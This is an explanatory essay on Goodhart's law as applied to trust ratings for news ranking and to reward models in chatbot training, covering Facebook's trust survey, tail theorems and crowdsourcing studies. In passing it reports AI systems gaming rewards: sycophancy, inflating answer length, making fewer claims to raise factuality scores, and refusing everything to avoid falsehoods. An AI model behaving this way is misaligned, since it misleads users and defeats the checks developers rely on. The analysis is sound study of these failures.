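# Can trust and truthfulness survive being made optimization targets?

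## What it means to make trust or truthfulness a target

Until January 2018 Facebook ranked posts in people's feeds mainly by how likely each user was to click on, like, comment on or share them. That month it announced that it would also survey users about which news outlets they recognised and how much they trusted them, and show more news from outlets that a wide range of people trusted. AI developers have done something similar. They can train a chatbot on its users' approval, but also on whether its statements hold up when checked, or on whether people of opposed politics find its answers fair. In each case a company rewards a measure that seems to go with something people value in a source of information.

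### Ranking and training by a score

Ranking by predicted engagement works as follows. When a user opens the app, the platform gathers the posts it could show. For each post a statistical model, fitted to records of past behaviour, estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

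score = (weight of a click × probability of a click) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected engagement, counting a click as 1 and a comment as 5 (all numbers here are invented). A sober report with a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15. An angry post with chances of 6% and 3% scores 0.21 and ranks first. If the platform then multiplies each score by a survey rating of the publisher, say 0.8 for the report's publisher and 0.5 for the angry post's, the scores become 0.12 and 0.105, and the report ranks first. Both publishers now have a reason to care about the survey.

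Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. They then usually train it further on human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), so equal scores give a probability of one half and a wide gap makes the preference nearly certain. The score then becomes the target in reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

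At that stage, no human needs to look at the answers. Training pushes the model toward answers that raters are predicted to approve of, and raters may approve of an answer because it is right, or because it is confident, long or agreeable. This is one cause of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For some tasks, such as mathematics, developers can replace the raters with an automatic check of the answer.

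Clicks, survey ratings and reward-model scores are proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something people value but can't measure directly. An optimization target is a quantity that a ranking system, a training process or a person is rewarded for raising. A number can be a proxy for decades without being a target. For example, pollsters have long asked people whom they trust, and hardly anyone's income depended on the answers.

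In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) described what happened when British governments turned proxies into targets for schools, hospitals and police forces. She observed that even the people who devised the performance indicators knew them to be "at very best surrogates for the real objectives". If one examination board sets easier papers, for example, schools have reason to choose it even if its syllabus is worse, and pass rates rise without students learning more. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once it becomes a target.

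### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether ratings of trust can become misleading, as exam passes can, depends on what they are meant to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. The attitude is one of relying on another party, and the property is that of deserving such reliance through competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. A reader's trust in a newspaper can change while the newspaper's trustworthiness stays the same, and vice versa. The sociologist Karen Cook, in *Trust in Society*, calls confusing the two perhaps the most common flaw in the literature on trust, and adds that much popular concern about trust is really concern that people and institutions do not deserve it.

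Philosophers disagree about what turns plain reliance into trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argues that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had never counted on his goodwill. Someone who trusts another person leaves something valued within that person's reach and counts on them not to harm it. Baier therefore first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". After a poisoning scare, shoppers with nowhere else to go still buy from the local shop, relying on it without trusting it.

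On this account, a click is poor evidence of trust. People open links out of curiosity or habit, and usually risk nothing they value. Baier also held that trust is not always worth having, because exploitation and conspiracy thrive on it just as justice and fellowship do, and that destroying it can be right.

The political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), replaced the goodwill in Baier's account of trust with interest. In his account, Ann trusts Bob to do something because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reason to take her interests into account. Hardin called this encapsulated interest because Bob's interests contain Ann's. Trust is a three-part relation, A trusts B to do X, and it can depend on X. In Cook's example, one might trust a friend with the mail and the cat but not with the car.

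Both accounts have well-known problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges Hardin's account with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He is reliable and wants the relationship to continue, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Critics of Baier reply that people trust strangers without assuming the strangers bear them goodwill. And a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

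This dispute affects what making trust a target can achieve. If Hardin is right, paying publishers for their readers' trust might make them more trustworthy, because it gives them a stake in keeping those readers. If motive matters as Baier thought, the payment buys at most reliable conduct, and only while the payments continue. That may be good enough for a news feed, since someone who wants correct reports about a flood does not need the newspaper's goodwill. But the incentive works only where readers notice that a publisher has failed them. Otherwise, the publisher can keep their trust without being trustworthy.

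O'Neill took this as a reason to change the aim. "More trust is not an intelligent aim," she told an audience at the Houses of Parliament in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* She proposed aiming instead for trust that people place in the trustworthy and refuse to the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the particular matter. She has competent, honest friends whom she would not ask to post a letter, because they forget. In a Gresham College lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she added that nobody can obtain trust directly, since the other party gives or withholds it, but a person or firm can be trustworthy and offer evidence of it. Her example is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. This policy is evidence because it makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, and a shop that sold bad socks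 could not afford it.

Much of the evidence readers have about a website costs less to produce than a refund. Cook describes work by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta on what they call the secondary problem of trust: before deciding whether to trust a person, one has to decide whether to trust the signs that the person is trustworthy, and opportunists mimic those signs. O'Neill remarked in the auditing lecture that misplaced trust is worth nothing to those who place it but can be worth a good deal to people in the business of duping them. A platform that pays for trust makes misplaced trust worth more to those people.

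O'Neill says that opinion polls record opinions, and that a sensible person whom a pollster asks about trust in fishmongers would reply "To do what?" Polls don't allow for that reply, so respondents average over the good and bad fishmongers they have known and over everything a fishmonger might do. Their answers may also not match how they act. In the 2002 lectures, O'Neill noted that people who say they distrust institutions go on relying on them even where they could opt out. Social scientists often overlook this mismatch. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes a review of the empirical work which found that researchers tend to equate trust with whatever their survey questions or experimental games measure. A question about one named outlet's news reporting is less open to O'Neill's criticism than a question about "the media", but it still records an attitude.

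### Truthfulness

Truthfulness is narrower than trustworthiness because it concerns only what a speaker says. It means saying what is true and what one believes, with no more confidence than one's evidence supports. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams divided it into two virtues, accuracy, which aims at finding out the truth, and sincerity, which aims at telling it. He argued for them with what Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book calls a "fictional genealogy", a made-up story about why human beings would need such virtues. In the story, people need them because they pool information. A lookout on a hill, for instance, can see a fire that the people in the valley cannot, but he is useful to them only if he looks properly and doesn't lie about what he sees.

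Accuracy in this sense is a trait of a person. Peter Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, explains it as trying to figure out what is true about the world and other people. Someone can try hard and still be wrong. Engineers use "accuracy" to mean the share of a model's answers that are correct. A score measures only whether the answers are correct, so a chatbot that guesses correctly on a multiple-choice test gets the same mark as one that works the answer out.

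Sincerity is harder to score, because the scorer would have to compare what a speaker says with what the speaker believes, and it is not settled what should count as a belief for a language model. The part of the definition about confidence is easier to score. If a forecaster attaches a probability to each of many claims, anyone can later count what fraction of the claims given a 90% probability came true.

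### Three cases

Three examples show that a person can have one of these properties without another. Bernard Madoff was an American financier whose investment business was exposed as a vast fraud in December 2008, and O'Neill uses his clients as an example of too much trust. In Greek legend, Cassandra prophesied truly to the Trojans, but no one believed her. O'Neill also describes, in her 2002 lectures, a passer-by who honestly gives a stranger the wrong directions.

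| | Do people trust them? | Are they trustworthy? | Is what they say accurate? | Are they sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff, before the collapse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cassandra | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The passer-by | Yes, until the stranger gets lost | Honest, but not competent about the streets | No | Yes |

A survey measures only the first of these columns. Madoff's clients would have reported a great deal of trust in 2007 and almost none in 2009, though he was equally undeserving in both years. The drop would have reflected his exposure, a year or more too late to help anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who deserves it. The clients didn't have to be foolish to trust Madoff, because years of steady account statements looked like good evidence. Madoff himself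 may have had accuracy in Williams's sense, since he presumably knew how little money there was.

A low trust rating can be accurate even when the person rated is right. Cassandra's prophecies were true, but the Trojans did not believe her, so a feed that ranked prophets by trust would put her last. The mistake would be to treat that ranking as evidence that her prophecies were false. O'Neill compares her to professionals who do trustworthy work but hear that the public distrusts them, except that the public still wants their services. Continued demand for a good doctor can therefore be evidence against a bad poll. Cassandra had no such second source of evidence, and an accuracy check could have shown she was right only after the Greeks had come out of the wooden horse.

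Even the passer-by, seemingly the mildest case, may have lapsed in truthfulness without lying. Baier writes that when we ask strangers the way, we trust them to direct us properly "or to tell us so if they do not know". If the passer-by was guessing and did not admit it, the directions conveyed more confidence than the evidence allowed. Madoff and the passer-by would have scored equally well in a survey taken before anything went wrong and equally badly in a fact-check, so neither method separates a swindler from someone who made an honest mistake. Asking people directly whether a speaker seems sincere would not help much, since swindlers are good at seeming sincere.

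Ratings of trust still have some value, because people who deal with a source repeatedly learn something about it. Cook reports experiments by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi in which people with high general trust were better than distrustful people at predicting whether partners would cooperate or defect, so their trust was not mere gullibility. Whether the same holds for readers who rate a news site they have barely visited is a separate empirical question.

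### The measures and the question

Platforms and developers have tried three families of measure:

- Trust ratings collect people's reports of trust or approval and treat them as a sign that the source deserves it.
- Measures of cross-partisan agreement favour content that wins approval from people who usually disagree with one another, as in Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections on X.
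- Accuracy scores compare statements with a fact-checker's verdict, an answer key or the way events turn out.

For both trust and truthfulness, the question is when raising the measure still raises the thing it stands for. A correlation between the measure and that thing is not enough to show this. Suppose the outlets with the highest trust ratings also make the fewest errors, on average. A platform that shows more of their articles can expect fewer errors in its feed immediately because the mix has changed. Then the outlets respond. One hires fact-checkers, makes fewer mistakes and slowly gains in the ratings. Another stops running stories that annoy its readers and gains faster. The rating keeps tracking accuracy only as long as checking facts is the easier way to raise it, or the platform can block the other ways.

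## Why a measure loses its meaning when it is optimized

An outlet that gains trust by dropping stories its readers dislike illustrates a problem that social scientists described in the 1970s. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people try to use it for control. For example, if spending has always moved with the money supply, a central bank may try to steer spending by steering the money supply, and then find that the two no longer move together. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently and before Goodhart did.

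Campbell's version is more pessimistic than Goodhart's. He wrote that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's observation would hold if trust ratings stopped tracking accuracy, even if journalism stayed as good as before. On Campbell's account, journalism would also get worse, because editors would shift time from reporting to improving their ratings.

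The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) attributes this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who in 1997 popularised a formulation by Keith Hoskin. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a platform that ranks by a somewhat gamed rating may still do much better than one that ranks at random. How much better depends on what else affects the rating besides what it is meant to measure.

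### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure loses its meaning when it is optimized: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but need different remedies.

Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, even when nobody games the measure. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Suppose a platform asks 50 readers to rate each of 5,000 small news sites and promotes the 50 sites with the highest averages. Some of those sites are good, and others happened to draw generous readers. If the platform repeats the survey, their ratings will fall on average, even though the sites haven't changed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but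 the team will be less exceptional in skill than in height. The platform can correct its expectations by adjusting every rating toward the average. But if every site had the same number of raters, this doesn't change the ranking, so the platform still promotes the same 50 sites.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among ordinary chatbots, the one that makes the fewest false statements is probably the best informed. But if developers push the number of false statements to zero, they may end up with a chatbot that declines to answer anything. This problem would not show up in past data, because no ordinary chatbot behaves like that.

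Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal but raising the measure does not advance the goal. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Careful editors may lead a newspaper both to print more corrections and to make fewer serious mistakes. If a platform rewards corrections, newspapers will print more of them, many about the spelling of names, but their editors will be no more careful than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often longer. A reward model can then learn to score length itself, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

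The adversarial kind involves someone else with their own aims. For example, a site owner might pay people to rate the site highly. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who already had such aims from people who develop them because of the reward. In a possibly untrue story that illustrates the second case, British authorities in India offered money for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. Swindlers wanted readers long before any platform rewarded trust, but a reward for trust could also attract people who would otherwise not have bothered.

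Demski and Garrabrant expect these problems to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. An adversary has a reason to wait until the score matters, so a pilot can go well and reveal very little about what will happen after launch.

### A worked example

Give every article in a feed two hidden numbers, its quality and the amount that gaming adds to its score. The platform sees only the sum:

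score = quality + gaming

In this example, a score is the sum of quality and everything else that affects the score. Both parts are measured from their averages, so a negative number means less than usual. At first, they vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1). The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.71, which would please many survey researchers.

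Now the platform shows only the top 1% of articles by score. Their average score is about 3.77. Quality and gaming contribute equally to the variation in scores, so half of this, 1.88, is quality. If the platform could select directly on quality, the average would be 2.67. Selecting by score still improves the feed a great deal, capturing about 71% of the available gain, but anyone who took the score at face value would overestimate the quality of the selected articles by a factor of two.

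The result depends on how common extreme gaming is. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Suppose gaming follows a heavy-tailed curve with the same average and standard deviation as before (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). Under the bell curve, about one article in a billion has gaming above 6. Under the heavy-tailed curve, about one in a thousand does. Average quality among the selected articles then looks like this:

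| Articles shown | Selected on quality itself | By score, normal gaming | By score, heavy-tailed gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 2.80 | 0.24 |

The heavy tail does no harm when selection is mild. Average quality peaks at about 1.4, when the platform shows the top 3 or 4% of articles. As selection gets stricter, it falls back toward zero, the average for all articles before selection. The top 0.1% have an average score of about 9.2, of which only half a point is quality. Because the score keeps rising, a platform that tracked only the score would conclude that its feed was still improving.

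If gaming follows a bell curve, an article with a very high score most likely has a good deal of both quality and gaming, whereas if gaming is heavy-tailed, the article most likely has ordinary quality and an enormous amount of gaming. When quality follows a standard normal distribution, the average quality of articles scoring above a cutoff equals the score's probability density at the cutoff divided by the share of articles above it. As the cutoff rises, this ratio keeps growing with bell-curve gaming, but with the heavy tail used here it is roughly 3 divided by the cutoff, so it shrinks.

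### What the tail theorems say

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the example is typical. In their model, the score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, increasingly strict selection brings expected true value back to its level without selection. If the error's tail is thin enough, as in a bell curve, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without bound as selection gets stricter.

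Kwa and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually penalise a model in training for straying far from its starting point, hoping to keep it where the reward model's errors are small. If those errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty does not guarantee that a model with a higher reward is more useful. A model can raise its average reward to any level by very rarely giving an answer with an extremely high score. This barely changes its overall behaviour, and the model can be no more useful than when it started. The researchers then examined two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed on the whole, including those that one model gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though the researchers did not measure them directly.

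El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked whether a higher score still goes with more of the goal among the items with the highest scores. They call it weak Goodhart when that correlation drops to about zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong Goodhart when it turns negative, so that further optimization does harm. The outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning the score minus the goal. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy is exponential, the goal rises to a plateau as optimization continues. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal rises, then falls sharply back to where it began. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide to the goal even among the highest-scoring items.

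They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy between score and goal follows a power law. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. No survey of trust comes close to that. The rule is rough, and in the worked example above, where quality has no upper limit, selection kept helping at much stricter cutoffs.

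The result of Kwa and colleagues about the training penalty holds even if the error depends on true value. Their results about selection assume that the two are independent, and so do all the theorems of El-Mhamdi and Hoang except one about the worst case. A reviewer of the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which reached the same conclusion about tails, found that assumption implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped it in their follow-up. They sort the outcomes by what happens to the goal itself as selection gets stricter:

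| Outcome | What happens to the goal | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, though the score becomes less and less informative | Both normal |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest where the goal is lowest |

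The 2025 definition of "strong" therefore requires a worse outcome than the 2024 definition did. In the worked example with heavy-tailed gaming, quality falls back to average but no further, so the example is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, dependence between them doesn't matter much. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance. For a high cutoff *m*, the average goal among selected items is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), which is *m*/2 in the example above. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that *a* is larger than *b*, which ensures that *a* + *c* is positive. Since *a* + *c* is the covariance of the score with the goal, in the normal case any score that starts out positively correlated with the goal keeps helping as selection gets stricter.

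When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, dependence between it and quality can make the outcome much worse. In the paper's example of a strong outcome, gaming is greatest where quality is close to zero, as might happen if sites with nothing to report put all their effort into their ratings. Selection then drives quality to its minimum. Oddly, this happens faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, so tail weight alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

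*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It also holds that the strong outcome is plausibly the default. The theorems don't show this, because the strong outcomes come from particular constructed cases, and nobody knows how common such cases are. The claim that the breaking point can't be located in advance is harder to dismiss, because whether a tail is heavy depends on the rarest cases, and a platform has the least data on those.

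One way to limit optimization, which Demski and Garrabrant call quantilizing, is to choose at random among good options instead of always taking the best. If a score overrates ordinary articles by at most 0.05 points on average, then a random pick from the top 10% is overrated by at most 0.5 points on average, and a random pick from the top 1% by at most 5 points. These limits no longer hold once publishers start writing different articles because of the score.

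### When people respond to the rule

So far the articles were fixed and the platform merely chose among them. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, let the people behind the data react. In their model a website has a true quality and a gaming ability. The platform sets each site's rank by multiplying its score by a weight and adding a constant. Each site then inflates its score in proportion to the weight times its gaming ability:

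score = quality + (ease of gaming × weight × gaming ability)

The platform wants rank to match quality, and its loss is the average squared difference between them. Suppose the ease of gaming is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. A naive platform fits its weight on the scores to data from before anyone had a reason to game, and gets 1. Once the sites start gaming the scores, its loss is 1, the same as if it had ignored the scores and ranked every site the same.

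A less naive platform notices that the sites have changed, fits the weight again, watches them respond, and repeats until the weight settles at 0.68, with a loss of about 0.32. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the platform can do better by committing to a lower weight, here 0.59, which reduces the loss to about 0.29. Because 0.68 is the best weight for the data the platform has at that point, a slightly lower weight barely increases the loss on that data. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

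A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain. Sites game less at that weight, so an analyst who studied the resulting data would find that they justify raising it to 0.74. That recommendation would be correct for those data, but following it would bring the gaming back. Competition makes restraint harder, because a platform too small to influence the sites' behaviour gains nothing by underusing its data.

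The best weight can be above the naive one when worse sites are better at gaming, provided gaming is mild. It is always below the naive one when quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated or positively correlated. Frankel and Kartik think a negative correlation is plausible for sellers who buy fake reviews. Gaming then brings the worst sellers' scores closer to the rest, so the platform has to give the remaining differences more weight. The model also treats all effort to raise a score as waste. If outlets raise their trust ratings by hiring fact-checkers, the platform has a reason to give the ratings more weight than the model implies.

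In Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, creators can do both at once. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much to use gaming tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do it. But readers dislike tricks, and they leave if an article is worse than whatever else they could be doing. In the simplest version,

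engagement = quality + tricks

reader's benefit = quality − tricks/tolerance + baseline

Suppose tolerance and baseline are both 1. A creator who invests nothing in quality can use one unit of tricks before readers leave, for an engagement score of 1. A creator who uses three units of tricks must supply two units of quality to keep readers, and scores 5. The top-ranked article therefore has the most quality and the most tricks, and its readers get zero benefit. A platform that checked would find that its metric correlated with quality.

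Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from 1,730 Twitter users who had answered questions about tweets in their feeds. They used the anger a reader saw in a tweet as the measure of tricks and its number of favourites as the measure of quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. Both correlations are weak, and favourites are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites directly, the same correlation would appear even if angrier tweets were no better.

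In the model, when all readers are alike and the baseline is positive, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. When readers differ, either can be better for them. Making tricks harder also lowers the quality of what readers consume, because creators still need the tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might benefit from publishing their metrics, which makes gaming easier.

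In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, easier gaming always makes the platform's ranking less accurate. The results differ because in the clickbait model a creator has to make up for tricks with quality or lose the reader. That requires readers to see both the tricks and the quality. A reader can see that a headline is sensational but usually can't see that a quotation is invented, so a creator who invents quotations doesn't need to compensate with better work. For falsehoods that readers can't detect, Frankel and Kartik's model seems the better guide, and making them easier to produce would not help.

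### What to expect of trust, agreement and accuracy scores

A score that works well when a platform or developer uses it lightly is only weak evidence that it will work under heavier use. The score can stay highly correlated with what it is meant to measure across all items even as gamed items fill the top ranks. A check should therefore cover the highest-scoring items, some time after everyone has learned that the score counts, and it has to use something the system does not reward. For example, a platform that ranks by trust could have fact-checkers examine a sample of articles from its most trusted outlets and keep the results out of the ranking.

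How far one determined party can push a score matters more than how much the average party games it. If anyone can vote in a trust rating, a site that can buy thousands of votes can push its score far above what it deserves. Surveying randomly chosen people prevents this, though a site can still become popular by flattering its readers. Agreement scores are harder to game because they require approval from people who usually disagree. But coordinated raters can pose as both camps, as attackers on Community Notes do, and people in both camps can sincerely share a mistake. Accuracy checks leave the least room for gaming, but only where they cover everything that matters. Elsewhere, parties exploit what the checks leave out. A language model, for instance, might raise its factuality score by making fewer claims.

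If the outside check stops rising or starts to fall while the score keeps climbing, the measure may have failed. A gap between the two is not enough to show this. With normal gaming in the worked example, quality rises only half as fast as the score, but the platform still gains from every step.

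## Ratings of trust as a signal for ranking news and websites

When Facebook decided in January 2018 to favour trusted news sources, it asked its users to judge them, partly because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want the company to do it. Facebook had also consulted experts, but Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said this had turned up "a massive amount of disagreement" about what makes a publication credible, as Seetharaman (2018) reported in *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation*.

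Facebook's questionnaire had only two questions, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is Facebook's News Survey*. Users answered yes or no to whether they recognised a website, then rated how much they trusted it on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "entirely".

Facebook discarded the trust ratings of anyone who did not recognise the site. It also looked for trust among people with a wide range of reading habits, so that an outlet could not succeed on the trust of its own audience alone. In tweets collected by Nieman Lab (2018), Mosseri called the result a big signal for publishers Facebook had data on and "not a signal at all" for the rest.

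### Readers compared with fact-checkers

David Rand, a psychologist then at Yale, began by listing reasons why the plan was a terrible idea, and then realised he could test it, as he recounts in Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018). He and Gordon Pennycook ran two surveys of about 1,000 Americans each and published the results in 2019. They used Facebook's questions and a list of 60 websites: 20 mainstream outlets, 20 "hyperpartisan" sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and 20 sites that published made-up news. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5:

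| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about mainstream outlets but hardly disagreed about the others. Republicans even trusted MSNBC, which many of them considered left-leaning, more than Breitbart. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the lay ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

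Rand told MIT Sloan that this was the highest correlation he had found in any experiment, and attributed it to both groups' distrust of the fake and hyperpartisan sites. Agreement about the worst sites can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose fact-checkers rate three good outlets 3.5, 4 and 4.5, laypeople rate them 4.5, 4 and 3.5, and everyone gives six bad sites a 1. The correlation is about 0.95, even though laypeople ranked the good outlets in the opposite order from fact-checkers.

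The real ratings were surely better than that, but the example shows why a platform can rely on ratings more to demote the worst sites than to rank the rest. Partisanship mattered more at the top of the list. Both parties trusted PBS most, but Republicans put Fox News second and Democrats put *The New York Times* second.

### What unfamiliarity reveals

Pennycook and Rand also tried Facebook's rule of discarding ratings from people who did not recognise a site, a rule Rand called "a terrible idea". With the rule applied, the crowd was much worse at telling the three kinds of site apart.

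An invented example shows how Facebook's rule, which counts only the raters who know a site, can rank a fake news site above a newspaper. Of 1,000 raters, 30 know the fake site and give it a 4, while the other 970 have never heard of it and give it a 1. The newspaper is familiar to 800 raters, who give it a 3 on average, and the other 200 give it a 1. Averaged over everyone, the newspaper gets 2.6 and the fake site 1.1. Under Facebook's rule, the newspaper gets 3 and the fake site 4. In the actual data, the rule narrowed the gap between the kinds of site but did not reverse their order. The cause was similar, because, as Rand pointed out, the people who know fake news sites are mostly the people who like them.

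The 970 raters have some evidence for their distrust, even though they seem to be guessing. They have followed the news for years without coming across this site, which would be surprising if it were a major newspaper. Distrust is therefore a reasonable default, and it is right about most fake sites. Trust does not depend on fame alone, since people knew Breitbart and Infowars better than other hyperpartisan sites but did not trust them correspondingly more.

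Still, these ratings depend heavily on how well known a site is. In a later experiment, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?*, found that mainstream sites scored 0.74 points higher than the others on the five-point scale. The difference shrank to 0.34 after controlling for whether each rater recognised each site. More than half of the mainstream advantage was therefore associated with recognition, which a publisher can buy through advertising without becoming more accurate.

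A fake news site may not even need to advertise to seem familiar. Before the 2017 German election, the political scientist Bernhard Clemm asked more than 400 people in Germany to rate ten outlets. Three were unprofessional sites that published invented or distorted stories under plausible names such as "Newsblitz". *Facebook wants its users to drive out fake news* (Clemm, 2018) reports that people who said they knew these sites trusted them almost as much as the large professional outlets, and at least as much as two small partisan newspapers with real journalists. Most respondents had probably never seen the sites. Clemm suspected that a name can feel familiar because it resembles others. For example, the name of the "Denver Guardian", a fake outlet, resembles those of both the *Denver Post* and the *Guardian*.

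Clemm's remedy was to consider how many people recognise a site. Almost twice as many respondents recognised the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk as recognised 24-aktuelles.com, a scam site with nearly the same trust score. Counting recognition would help against small fake sites, at least until they started advertising, but it would also hurt careful outlets that are new or little known. Rand said that counting everyone's ratings keeps out bad sites and some good ones, while counting only the ratings of people who know a site lets in both good and bad sites. The Reuters Institute's *Which Brands do we Trust and Why?* raised a similar concern about digital outlets competing with long-established brands.

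Epstein and colleagues suggest showing raters some articles from a site before they rate it, or having them rate articles without knowing the source and then averaging those ratings for each site. Either method would give an unknown but careful outlet a chance at a good rating. But a site that mostly reprinted ordinary news and occasionally published a fabrication could also do well under both.

### Raters who know that their answers count

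People have little reason to lie in an academic survey about which websites they trust. But if their answers affect what millions of others see, partisans might give top ratings to their own side's sites, even ones they distrust. Epstein and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether this happens.

The researchers recruited Americans through Lucid, a survey company, using quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region, and 984 completed the survey. Each participant rated ten mainstream outlets, ten hyperpartisan sites and ten fake news sites, drawn from a list of 89. Before the ratings, the researchers told a random half of the participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook to help highly trusted sites reach more of its users.

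This information had no detectable effect on discernment, the difference between the ratings of mainstream sites and of all other sites. Discernment was 0.02 points lower in the informed group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 lower to 0.08 higher. A large loss is therefore unlikely, though a loss of up to about a sixth of the 0.74-point difference remains possible. For the 60 sites that fact-checkers had also rated, the fact-checkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the uninformed group's ratings and 0.88 with the informed group's. The uninformed group's ratings also replicated Pennycook and Rand's original finding.

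Epstein and colleagues found that the gap between the average Democratic and Republican ratings of each site was slightly larger in the informed group (p = 0.035). They had not planned this test in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If the effect is real, some informed participants shaded their answers in a partisan direction, but Democrats and Republicans did so about equally, and the effects cancelled out in the overall ratings. If one party's supporters had shaded their answers much more than the other's, the averages would have changed.

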